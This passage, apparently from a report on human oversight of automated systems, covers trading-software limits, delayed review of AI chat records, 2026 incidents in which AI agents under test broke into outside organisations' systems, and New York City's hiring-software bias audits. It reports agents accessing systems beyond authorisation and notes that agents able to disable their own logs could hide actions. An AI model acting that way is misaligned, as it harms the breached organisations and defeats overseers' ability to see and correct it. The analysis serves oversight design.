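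A kill function cancels orders that are waiting at an exchange, but it cannot undo completed trades, and a faulty program can go on sending new orders unless someone shuts it down as well. Shutting it down can also cause harm. If a firm's software buys one share and sells a similar one to offset the risk, stopping it between the two trades leaves the firm with a risk it never meant to take. The regulation therefore requires firms to plan how to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and to be able to trace each order to the algorithm that sent it.

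In exceptional circumstances, a firm can send a specific order that its controls have blocked, if the risk management function checks the order and a designated person authorises it. That person sees only a few orders, which the software has already flagged as unusual, whereas a programmer who has to approve every action of a coding agent sees mostly harmless actions.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

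Citigroup had many of the controls that Knight lacked. On 2 May 2022, one of its London traders meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed the value into the field for the number of units. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explained why it fined Citigroup £27.8 million.

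The software showed the trader 711 warnings in a single pop-up, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* adds that 65 of these were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader overrode all at once. A second pop-up gave the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

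| Stage | Value of the orders |
|---|---|
| The trader's mistaken basket | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | $248 billion |
| Blocked on entering the trading algorithm | About $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | $163 billion |
| Actually sold | $1.4 billion |

The trader cancelled the remaining orders 14 minutes after placing them. By then, a broad index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%, and Citigroup had lost $48 million.

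The table strongly supports automatic limits, which stopped hundreds of billions of dollars of orders after the trader had dismissed every warning that could be dismissed. The algorithm also helped. To get a good price, it divided the orders into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, and this slowed the trading enough that 14 minutes was still quick enough to prevent most of the sales. A policy-setter who limits how fast a system can act gives the people watching it more time to intervene.

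The failures occurred where limits were missing or too high. Citigroup had no hard block on the total value of a basket in London, although its New York desk had had one since 2013. It did have a hard limit of $2 billion on each item, but the average item in the mistaken basket was worth only $1.3 billion, so most of the trader's mistake could pass. The limit was about 12,000 times the average value of an item in the intended basket, which would have been about $166,000.

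Citigroup raised another limit, the threshold for suspending live orders, when markets became volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic, presumably because ordinary orders were triggering it too often. The FCA found that the bank then failed to review whether the new level was still effective.

The people who were supposed to monitor the trading in real time did not make up for these gaps. Because of staff leave, the usual team had handed over its duties eight minutes before the mistake, and the team that took over mainly watched orders from outside clients. It did not pass on any of the 284 information alerts from the trade. A third team's software had filtered out all but eight of those alerts, and the team sent its first email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

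### What advance limits catch and miss

Advance limits work best when someone can foresee a type of harm and a program can quickly measure what would cause it. For example, a program can check an order's value, the number of times a strategy has run and a firm's total exposure. A limit on any of these applies to the millionth order as reliably as to the first, and does not depend on a person staying alert.

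But a system can do a great deal of harm without breaking a limit. The risk manager in the bank example let the software refuse loans below 10,000 euros by itself. If it wrongly refuses a thousand people who each asked for 9,000 euros, every refusal is within her limit. Market manipulation can work the same way. A firm may mislead other traders about demand by placing ordinary-looking orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept. No single order reveals the scheme, so the EU's rules rely on surveillance of the whole pattern.

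A limit on small actions can also miss their combined effect. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, expects firms to limit both an original order and the smaller orders an algorithm makes from it, and to check that the smaller orders don't add up to more than the original. Knight's router failed because its smaller orders did exceed the originals. ESMA's guidance for national regulators, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), also says that traders must not be able to get around a hard block by splitting up a large order.

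Policy-setters also tend to prepare for the last failure. In October 2011, Knight mistakenly used test data to produce real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for different reasons. Knight's limit on order prices had a similar gap, because it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. All 212 orders that set off Power Peg were of that kind.

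Setting a limit involves the same trade-off as a radiologist's decision about when to recall a patient. A low limit stops more mistakes but also blocks more legitimate orders, and staff whose normal work keeps getting blocked will ask for a higher one. ESMA suggests adding soft blocks at a lower level than the hard ones, which the trader can override only by doing something active, such as entering the order again. This is better than letting a trader dismiss 711 warnings with one click, but it still relies on the trader to notice the mistake, so a firm would be unwise to raise its hard limits just because it has good soft ones.

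### AI in trading

The 2017 regulation does not mention AI, but ESMA's non-binding briefing of February 2026 explains how the regulation's requirements apply to it. According to the briefing, the AI Act does not currently classify AI-based trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually. Article 14's requirements for human oversight therefore do not apply to AI-based trading for now, and oversight depends mostly on the trading rules.

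ESMA is particularly concerned that a firm may recalibrate a model many times, with no single change large enough to require a new test, until the model behaves quite differently from the version the firm originally tested. It wants firms to manage this risk and to consider retesting when they retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that some firms use AI to generate signals that a conventional algorithm then trades on, often with no human intervention. The limits on the conventional algorithm have to account for any signals the AI might produce, including ones its designers did not expect.

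A cap on order value does not depend on how the software chose the order, so it works as well for a neural network as for Knight's old code. A major advantage of enforcing limits outside the model is that they can block an order to sell $444 billion of shares without anyone having to understand why the model generated it.

ESMA is also stricter about human approval than Article 22 of the GDPR. It treats an order as algorithmic if software chose its price, size or timing, even if a trader authorises it. Firms therefore cannot avoid the duty to set limits by adding a human approver, which removes one incentive to hire people just to click "approve".

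### Limits that developers train into a model

A trading program can calculate the value of an order and block the order if the value exceeds a set limit. Many of the things that developers want a language model not to do, such as giving dangerous advice, are much harder to define or measure. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution state how each company wants its models to behave. The companies train their models to follow these documents, but training only makes a forbidden answer less likely, whereas a hard block in a trading system prevents a forbidden order from being sent as long as the block works.

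Manheim and Homewood count training as a form of control in advance, giving the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training. They also include the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before the user writes anything. A user with direct access to the model may be able to replace the system prompt, and someone who can train the model further may be able to remove its safety training. Manheim and Homewood describe these cases as the failure of a control rather than the lack of one. The distinction helps an investigator work out what went wrong, but a company that relies on such a control should plan for its failure.

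A company can enforce some limits on an AI agent in the program that carries out the model's requests. A ban on deleting messages, for example, would have protected the inbox of the safety researcher whose agent ignored her instruction to "confirm before acting". The company can limit spending or access to outside websites in the same way.

A program can enforce only rules that it can check. "Do not delete any message" is easy to enforce, but "do not delete any message that the user would miss" requires judgement. A company could have a second model check each deletion and a program automatically block whatever that model flags, but the second model could still fail to recognise an important message. A sensible arrangement is to enforce simple limits on the most damaging actions and use training for the many other choices.

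Neither the Model Spec nor the constitution is evidence of how often a model complies with it. Someone has to test the model, and a good result proves less than one might expect. Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 prompts that tempt it to break a rule, and it never does. If the model's true rate of violations is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^1000.

This is about 5% when p is 0.3%. With the usual 95% confidence, the tester can therefore conclude only that the model breaks the rule in fewer than about three in 1,000 such cases. If users send a million similar prompts a day, there could still be up to 3,000 violations a day. To show the rate is below one in a million, she would need about three million tests without a violation.

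The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones people will use. A person who wants a forbidden answer can keep rewording the request until something works, so the average over ordinary prompts is a poor guide to what that person can get from the model. Testers need to search for such prompts, measure how the model responds to ordinary use, and count the harmless requests it refuses. After the developer retrains the model, the old results may no longer apply.

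As with fairness in hiring, testers have to agree on a standard before they can count violations of a vague rule, such as a requirement to be honest.

### Does setting a limit count as control?

Baum and Laux count a policy-setter as a person on the loop only if she can revise the limits after seeing how the system behaves. They argue that setting limits in advance in this way may still work for AI agents that act too quickly, or on too large a scale, for people to correct individual actions.

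Manheim and Homewood are more cautious about relying on advance limits alone. Such limits are sufficient without continuing human oversight only if designers specify every relevant situation in which the limits must apply. Engineers can do this for a fuel-injection pump, which also works too quickly for anyone to supervise, but not for a system whose surroundings change or whose range of actions is open, such as most general-purpose AI agents. The two positions are compatible because a policy-setter can have real but insufficient control over a system.

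Being able to revise a limit is not enough for control either. The policy-setter's limits must also change what the system can do. Somebody at Knight could presumably have lowered its $2 million limit to $1 million, but this would have had no effect on the router.

Citigroup's suspension threshold did have an effect, and the bank had already revised it once in response to events. It was in principle the kind of revisable limit that Baum and Laux have in mind, but the bank raised it for an emergency and did not check later whether the higher limit still made sense. A temporary increase should therefore have an expiry date, so that the old limit returns unless someone gives a reason to keep the new one.

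ESMA expects firms to record how often each control is triggered and to use those records when they review it. But a limit that has never been triggered may be well chosen or far too high. Citigroup's $2 billion limit could have looked fine for years because nobody had made a large enough mistake. Firms could tell which is the case by sending deliberately wrong orders through a test system.

The power to revise a language model's limits is often divided. A developer that runs its own model can retrain it or change the filters around it. A company that uses the model through the developer's service can usually change only its own system prompt and what it allows the model to do, so it is a policy-setter only for those limits. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, it can no longer revise the copies that other people run. By Baum and Laux's test, the limits trained into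 those copies are then part of the design, and the developer no longer oversees them.

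## Reviewing records after an AI system has acted

A policy-setter can judge whether her limits still make sense only if somebody finds out what the system did under them. A delayed observer usually does this by reading the system's records some time later.

People often check the records only because everyone else missed an error. The organisers of a statistics course at one university chose delayed review from the start.

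### Tutors who read students' chats with an AI

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed the course for three months. Its 159 students worked on weekly exercises with an AI learning assistant in a chat window. The course's eight tutors, advanced computing students who also taught weekly classes and graded exercises, were responsible for checking the assistant. They read chats after they had ended, which Baum and Laux call the asynchronous mode, and had to give feedback on at least five a week.

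In the interface, tutors saw the whole conversation without the student's name and gave feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. They repeatedly complained that the assistant explained too much background and gave too much away in its hints. In week 9, the researchers wrote a new system prompt based on these complaints, instructing the assistant to keep its background explanations short and its hints less revealing.

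That was the only time the feedback changed the assistant. The lecturer wanted to know how good the feedback was and how it might affect the assistant before students had to work with the result. This was sensible, since the opinions of eight tutors could make a teaching tool worse. But it meant that a fault reported in the second week could keep affecting students until the ninth.

Faas and colleagues studied what the tutors' work is like and did not report what share of the assistant's faults the tutors caught. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026) describes a similar case, a course forum where 154 students asked an AI 569 questions in under three months and an instructor could endorse, edit or delete its answers. Most of the deleted answers were technically correct but were too complicated or addressed a different question from the one the student meant, so a reviewer who checked only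 the mathematics would have passed them.

Judgements of this kind need a standard, and the statistics tutors didn't have one. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one chat and its opposite in another, and said that giving feedback felt "like giving an opinion". Others asked for guidance so that they would all judge the same way. Faas and colleagues argue that a better interface could show tutors where they disagree but could not settle how much help the assistant should give, which somebody in charge of the course had to decide. Until then, the standard for each chat depended on which tutor read it.

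The tutors also found the work dull and doubted that it made any difference. Seven of the eight raised this doubt at the first workshop, after six weeks. All eight raised it at the second, about three weeks after the new system prompt, although most now rated their mastery of the task higher. A reviewer who never learns what became of his earlier comments has little reason to take care over the next one. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer needs causal power, which the tutors had once in the semester.

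Some tutors valued the task because they learned from the assistant's answers. Faas and colleagues warn that this could weaken the review. A tutor who learns from the assistant what a good explanation is will find less to criticise in its answers.

### How many records a reviewer has to read

The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant. If each tutor read five a week for twelve weeks, and no two tutors read the same one, they covered 480, or about a fifth. Whether such a sample contains a particular fault depends on how common the fault is. If it occurs in a share p of the records, a random sample of n records contains at least one example with probability

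1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of records with the fault | Chance of an example in 40 records (one week) | Chance in 480 records (twelve weeks) | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 33% | 99% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 38% | 2,995 |

The tutors notice a common fault, such as over-long explanations, in the first week. They would probably go all semester without seeing a fault that affects one record in a thousand, even a much more serious one such as a cruel reply to a student in distress. They would need to review about 3,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding an example, which is more than the course produced.

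The formula assumes the reviewer recognises the fault whenever he sees it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people working with a coding agent fixed only 39% of its hidden defects. A reviewer who recognised faults at that rate would need to check about 7,700 records instead of 3,000. Even then he would have found only one example, which he could easily dismiss as a one-off.

The sample also has to be random. From week 9, the tutors could filter chats by criteria such as length and choose which ones to read. Most liked this because it made the work less repetitive. But a tutor who picks long chats will learn little about faults in short ones and can't estimate how common any fault is overall. It would be better to pick part of each week's reading at random and let tutors choose the rest, since a tutor with a good hunch can find a rare fault much sooner than random sampling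 would.

### Who noticed the AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into other organisations' computers. The targets included the Medicare statistics portal, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These cases involve far more records than the statistics course and show how long a fault can stay in the records before anyone acts on it.

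| | Medicare statistics portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 11 to 13 July |
| First noticed | By 12 August, by OpenAI | In the week of 13 July, by Hugging Face |
| OpenAI traces it to its own agents | By 12 August | 18 to 20 July |
| OpenAI contacts the organisation | 10 September | Around 20 July |
| Public disclosure | Late September, by the Australian prime minister | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |

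Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. Software that used a language model to sort through the company's security records flagged the intrusion, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). The company then used other AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it still did not know whose model was responsible.

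Satter, Seetharaman and Cai report in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that OpenAI staff spotted clues in the company's internal logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had contained the attack, called the FBI and published its account. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told the reporters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

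OpenAI's own technical report on the incident also records earlier signs, with unexpected behaviour by its agents in May and an outage they caused in early July. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, reports that people at the company saw some of this at the time, but that those who dealt with the outage did not understand what it meant. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings in the weeks before the attack. The company already had the information and needed somebody to connect the May records with the July ones, so more logging would not have solved this problem.

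In the Medicare case, delayed review found a June breach that everyone had missed. OpenAI searched its older records after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that the search covered "billions" of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI then took another four weeks to email an address where the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read the email the next day during a routine inbox check. They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September.

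Of the 88 days from the breach to the shutdown, about 54 passed before OpenAI noticed, another 29 before it told the agency, and another five before the agency closed the portal. If OpenAI had sent the email on 12 August, it would have cut the total by a third without detecting the breach any sooner. Prime minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI apologised for its handling of the matter in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

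Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also breached outside organisations, in incidents dating back to April, so the public learned of the earliest ones at least three months after they happened. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that security experts commonly worry that AI companies have largely not known in real time what their agents were doing. By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations of possible effects on their websites and expected the rest of its review to take months. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company was putting the most severe cases first. That order is sensible, but reviewers have to judge severity from a first look, which can be wrong.

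The first account of the Medicare breach may have been wrong in this way. OpenAI wrote in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or keys). Its statement at the end of the month listed credentials among what the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI said both times that the model did not reach individual patients' records. Services Australia had meanwhile been checking its own logs to see whether the model had done more than OpenAI reported. An organisation that relies only on the developer's reading of the developer's records has no such check.

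### How much harm builds up during a delay

For a system that makes many similar decisions, a simple product gives the expected number of errors before a correction:

errors = actions per hour × error rate × latency in hours.

A system that takes 1,000 actions an hour and gets 0.1% of them wrong averages one error an hour, or 24 a day. The company can expect fewer than 0.1 errors if it corrects the fault within five minutes, and about 2,000 if it takes 12 weeks.

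Latency here should be measured up to the point when someone corrects the fault. In the statistics course, a tutor might read a chat the day after it took place, but if nobody fixed the assistant until week 9, students were exposed to the fault for weeks. A company that advertises daily log reviews should also be able to say how long it takes to correct the faults it finds.

The two calculations pull against each other. A fault in 0.1% of records takes about 3,000 randomly chosen records to find with 95% confidence. At five minutes each, one reviewer needs 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. A system running day and night at 1,000 actions an hour would make about 1,050 more errors in that time. Ten reviewers could finish in a little over three working days, and the system would make about 75. (This assumes a constant error rate and errors that don't affect each other. That fits loan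 refusals better than break-ins, where one success can make the next one easier.)

Multiplying the number of errors by the harm each one does gives a rough idea of whether review can wait. A tutor can wait until next month to deal with twenty-four over-long explanations a day because they do little harm, but twenty-four wrongly deleted databases would justify requiring someone to approve deletions in advance.

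### What delay makes possible

The extra time is useful because some faults, such as the bank model's slight bias against women, are visible only across many cases. If the model refuses 20% of men and 22% of women with the same finances, a reviewer needs about 6,500 applications from each sex for an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference. With a year's records, he can find the difference in an afternoon.

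Drift is also easier to see in records than during the work. Few participants in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues noticed that the AI was getting worse. Anyone who compared the AI's answers with the correct ones in batches of ten would have noticed the decline by the second batch.

That comparison depends on knowing the correct answers, which are often not available until later. A bank, for example, learns whether a loan was sound only when the customer repays it or fails to. A delayed observer can compare the original decision with the outcome, which a real-time evaluator could not have known. But the record of outcomes is also incomplete, since the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

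Finally, a delayed observer has time to think and to ask other people. The tutors could put a difficult chat aside and discuss it with a colleague, which a safety driver with two seconds to brake cannot do. This should make delayed review more careful, but a reviewer with no deadline and no visible effect on the system may put the work off. The tutors talked about their review work less and less as the semester went on.

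Reviewing records afterwards does not help with an action that nobody can undo. Hugging Face could revoke stolen credentials and rebuild the affected machines, but it could not take back what the agents had already read. Some harms that look reversible become permanent with time. A bank can grant a loan a month after wrongly refusing it, but by then somebody else may have bought the house the applicant wanted.

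Reviewers can repair an AI system's mistakes only if they can reach the people affected. At first, the tutors could not correct a student whom the assistant had misled, because the interface hid the students' names. From week 9 they could send an anonymous message to the student's inbox, but the student could not reply.

### What the records have to contain

A delayed observer sees only what the system recorded. Suppose a bank's software reads a monthly income as an annual one and refuses the application. If the log holds only the low score and the refusal, the decision will look correct. To find the error, the reviewer needs the payslip, or at least the figure the software took from it. They also need to know which model version and limits applied that day to tell whether the bank has already fixed the fault.

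A reviewer cannot test a bank's model for unfairness between men and women if the records leave out applicants' sex. The bank may have left it out to stop the model from using it. It could instead keep that information in a separate file that only the reviewer can open.

The final result is a particularly poor record of what an AI agent did, because the harm may lie in an intermediate step. Few of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited those steps. One of OpenAI's planned changes after the Hugging Face attack is to monitor its models' chains of thought, the working text that a model produces before it acts. This text may show what a model was trying to do when its action looks routine. However, it may be incomplete or misleading, so reviewers should compare it with the log of actions.

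Even with a complete log, reviewers can be unable to tell whether an action was wrong. One of OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key to query a reporting system at the Victorian health department. According to IT-Online, OpenAI says it is unclear how far this information was meant to be accessible, because that depends on the department's policies. Reviewers could see what the agent requested in OpenAI's logs, but only the department could tell them whether the agent had permission.

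The system under review should also have no control over its own records. One person told Satter and colleagues that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests at OpenAI, though the reporters could not establish a link with the Hugging Face attack. If an agent can switch off its own log, the log may omit the actions reviewers most need to see. The records should therefore go to a separate system as the agent works, with an alert if they stop arriving.

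Fuller logs reduce privacy. The statistics students knew that tutors might read their chats, but a student who is ashamed of a question may not ask it if he thinks someone he knows will see it. Faas and colleagues note that the changes that made the tutors' work more rewarding, such as messages to students, also made individual students more visible to the tutors.

### Do fast alerts turn review into monitoring?

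One could reply that the delay dates from when people read logs by hand. If software reads every record as it arrives and alerts a person within seconds, the delayed observer becomes a real-time monitor and most of the problems above disappear. Companies are moving toward this. After the July attack, Hugging Face changed its system so that serious warnings reach its staff within minutes. OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It had disabled certain safeguards for the tests to measure what the models could do.

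An alert that comes after an AI system has begun to act can still limit harm that unfolds slowly. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, so a warning in the first hour could have let someone at OpenAI stop most of it. That person would have been a delayed observer of the first intrusion and a real-time monitor of everything after it. An alert a minute later can't stop an action that takes a second, such as deleting a file or sending a password, although it may prevent the next one.

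Somebody also has to understand the alert and have the power to act on it. Knight Capital's staff generally did not read the emails that could have warned them, and OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal sat in an inbox for a day and a half. Neither company had designed its emails as urgent alarms, but a company that adds such alarms will soon have to deal with false ones. For the system with 24,000 actions a day, 24 of them wrong, software that flags 90% of the wrong actions and 1% of the correct ones will send about 260 alerts a day, or one every five or six minutes. Only about one in 12 of those alerts will be justified.

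The software would still miss two or three errors a day among the more than 23,000 records it passed as normal. That is about 0.01% of those records, so a reviewer would have to read some 30,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding one, ten times as many as before the company installed the alerts. Sampling alone is a poor way to look for errors this rare. The company would do better to plant known errors to test the software, compare decisions with their later outcomes, and make it easy for outsiders to report problems, since outsiders may notice a fault first, as Hugging Face did in July.

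## Yearly bias audits of hiring software in New York City

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) requires employers who use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and to publish the results. The auditor must be independent because a company that checks only its own records may not look hard for faults. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

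### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify job applicants or employees up for promotion, if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, software meets this condition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. The law also covers early screening, so an employer cannot avoid the law just by having a person make the final choice.

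Before using such a tool, the employer needs an audit less than a year old and must post a summary of it online. Candidates who live in the city must get at least ten business days' notice. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, if there is one. Employers do not have to offer one, so a candidate who distrusts the software may be able to avoid it only by not applying.

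The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, does not approve auditors, according to its guidance *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). According to the same guidance, Local Law 144 does not require any action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer can therefore publish an alarming audit and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

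### The impact ratio

The audit centres on one number for each group of candidates:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate.

Suppose a program advances 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women to an interview. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

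When a tool scores candidates without selecting anyone, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates.

The auditor has to calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The city's rules include an invented example that shows why the combinations matter, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Women have a ratio of 0.82 compared with men, which passes the four-fifths rule. But 12 of the 16 Hispanic men score above the median and only three of the 12 Asian women do, which gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. (With groups this small, a few different scores would also change the ratio a great deal.)

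A good ratio can hide a large difference in rejection rates. If a program advances 99% of men and 80% of women, the women's ratio is 0.81, although the program rejects women 20 times as often as men. A ratio based on how many applicants score above the median can also hide a large difference. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 90 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.11.

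The required calculations also leave out age and disability, so an audit can be complete without testing for either, even though federal law forbids discrimination on both grounds. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) notes that hiring software can discriminate through proxies for protected traits, such as a graduation year or the way someone speaks in a video interview.

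The ratio also does not measure validity, or whether the software picks people who can do the job. A program that chose at random would have a ratio close to 1.00 for every large group. A low ratio does not prove that a tool is unfair, because the applicants in one group may have more of the relevant experience. The ratio does not show whether an individual decision was right, either. If the software fails to register a nurse's licence and rejects her, the audit will not show the mistake unless such mistakes are more common in one group than in another.

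### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

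About 5% of the employers had posted an audit and 3% had posted a notice. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it does not represent the whole job market. It also included employers that the researchers had found in a pilot search for audits, which probably raised the percentage with a posted audit.

The study can't show whether the 95% of employers with no audit online broke the law. They may not use hiring software at all, or may use it in a way that the law does not cover. They may also have broken the law by skipping the audit or by not publishing one with bad results. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether it has complied. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

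Whether New York City requires a bias audit of a hiring tool depends on how the employer uses it. Suppose two companies buy the same program. The first gives the program's score 40% of the weight in choosing whom to interview and gives three other criteria 20% each. It needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. The second gives all four criteria 25%, so it needs no audit unless it lets the score overrule the others. An applicant could therefore get the same score at both companies but have the law's protection only at the first.

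The employer makes this judgement itself, and outsiders cannot see the weights. The weights on paper may also understate how much the score influences the people who see it, since hiring professionals in the European Commission's experiment followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. Wright and colleagues argue that the law should cover any tool that scores or ranks job seekers, however the employer claims to use it. More employers would then have to pay for audits of tools that matter little to their decisions, but an outsider who knew that an employer used such a tool could treat a missing audit as evidence of a breach.

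### Who chooses the data and pays the auditor

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but those audits may not be representative of the market. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8.

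Employers also have a financial incentive to keep their audits private. Publishing a ratio of 0.67 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit, which can cost an employer far more than the fine for not publishing. That fine is up to $1,500 for each day of use, or at most $547,500 a year by Wright and colleagues' calculation, and an employer faces it only if the agency finds out.

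Employers' risk of being sued has since shifted towards state law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, which allege that a practice harms one group more than others and require no proof of intent. But that December, New York State expressly added such claims to its human rights law, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. The state's change gives employers a stronger reason to fix biased tools, but perhaps also to hide unfavorable audit results.

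Employers also have some choice over what the auditor sees. An audit normally uses records of the tool's past decisions, but the agency's guidance lets an employer limit the records to a certain region or period if the audit explains why. Several employers can pool their records and rely on one audit, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. Suppose ten companies each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Nine advance 300 of each, while the tenth advances 300 men and 150 women. The tenth company's own ratio is 0.50, but the pooled ratio is 28.5% / 30% = 0.95, and all ten can publish the pooled figure.

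The calculation excludes applicants who don't state their sex or race, and the agency does not allow anyone to infer the missing details. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.90. If it also rejected 50 people of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the true ratio would be 0.60. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined 116 audits and found that such missing data could often conceal a failure of the four-fifths rule. The audit summary must give the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, so readers can at least see how much data is missing.

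An auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a few decisions can change the ratio a lot. Wright and colleagues found that 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups. In another of the city's invented examples, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8, at 0.79. The tool selected seven of 17, and one more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The auditor could omit this ratio, which is statistically defensible, but a group with few applicants may then never get a ratio.

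The auditor has little power to resist any of this. The employer or the vendor hires and pays the auditor, and can choose a different one next year. The rules on independence bar an auditor from owning shares in a client but not from depending on its fees. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A strict auditor and an accommodating one could both follow the rules and reach different results.

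### One problem found, or seventeen

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could correct for some of these weaknesses by checking the audits itself. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how well the agency had done so from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the agency's procedures and records, and made test calls to the city's 311 line, where residents can complain. They also re-examined 32 companies whose published audits the agency had reviewed.

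The agency had found one problem among the 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. If all 17 were real breaches, the agency had caught at most about 6% of them. The agency had a workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither.

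The sample probably makes the overall picture look better than it is, because it leaves out companies that had published nothing. All 32 companies had published an audit, and researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already found them. The comparison therefore shows only how well the agency checked companies that had made some effort to comply.

Complaints were supposed to reveal the others. But 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring software never reached the agency, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. A working telephone line would not have helped much, because candidates can hardly complain about software if nobody has told them it scored them. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers obey the law, although the agency told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations.

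The agency blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. (They write for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits.) The agency promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, track when annual audits fall due and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Those two refusals matter most, because better complaint handling doesn't address violations that candidates can't see.

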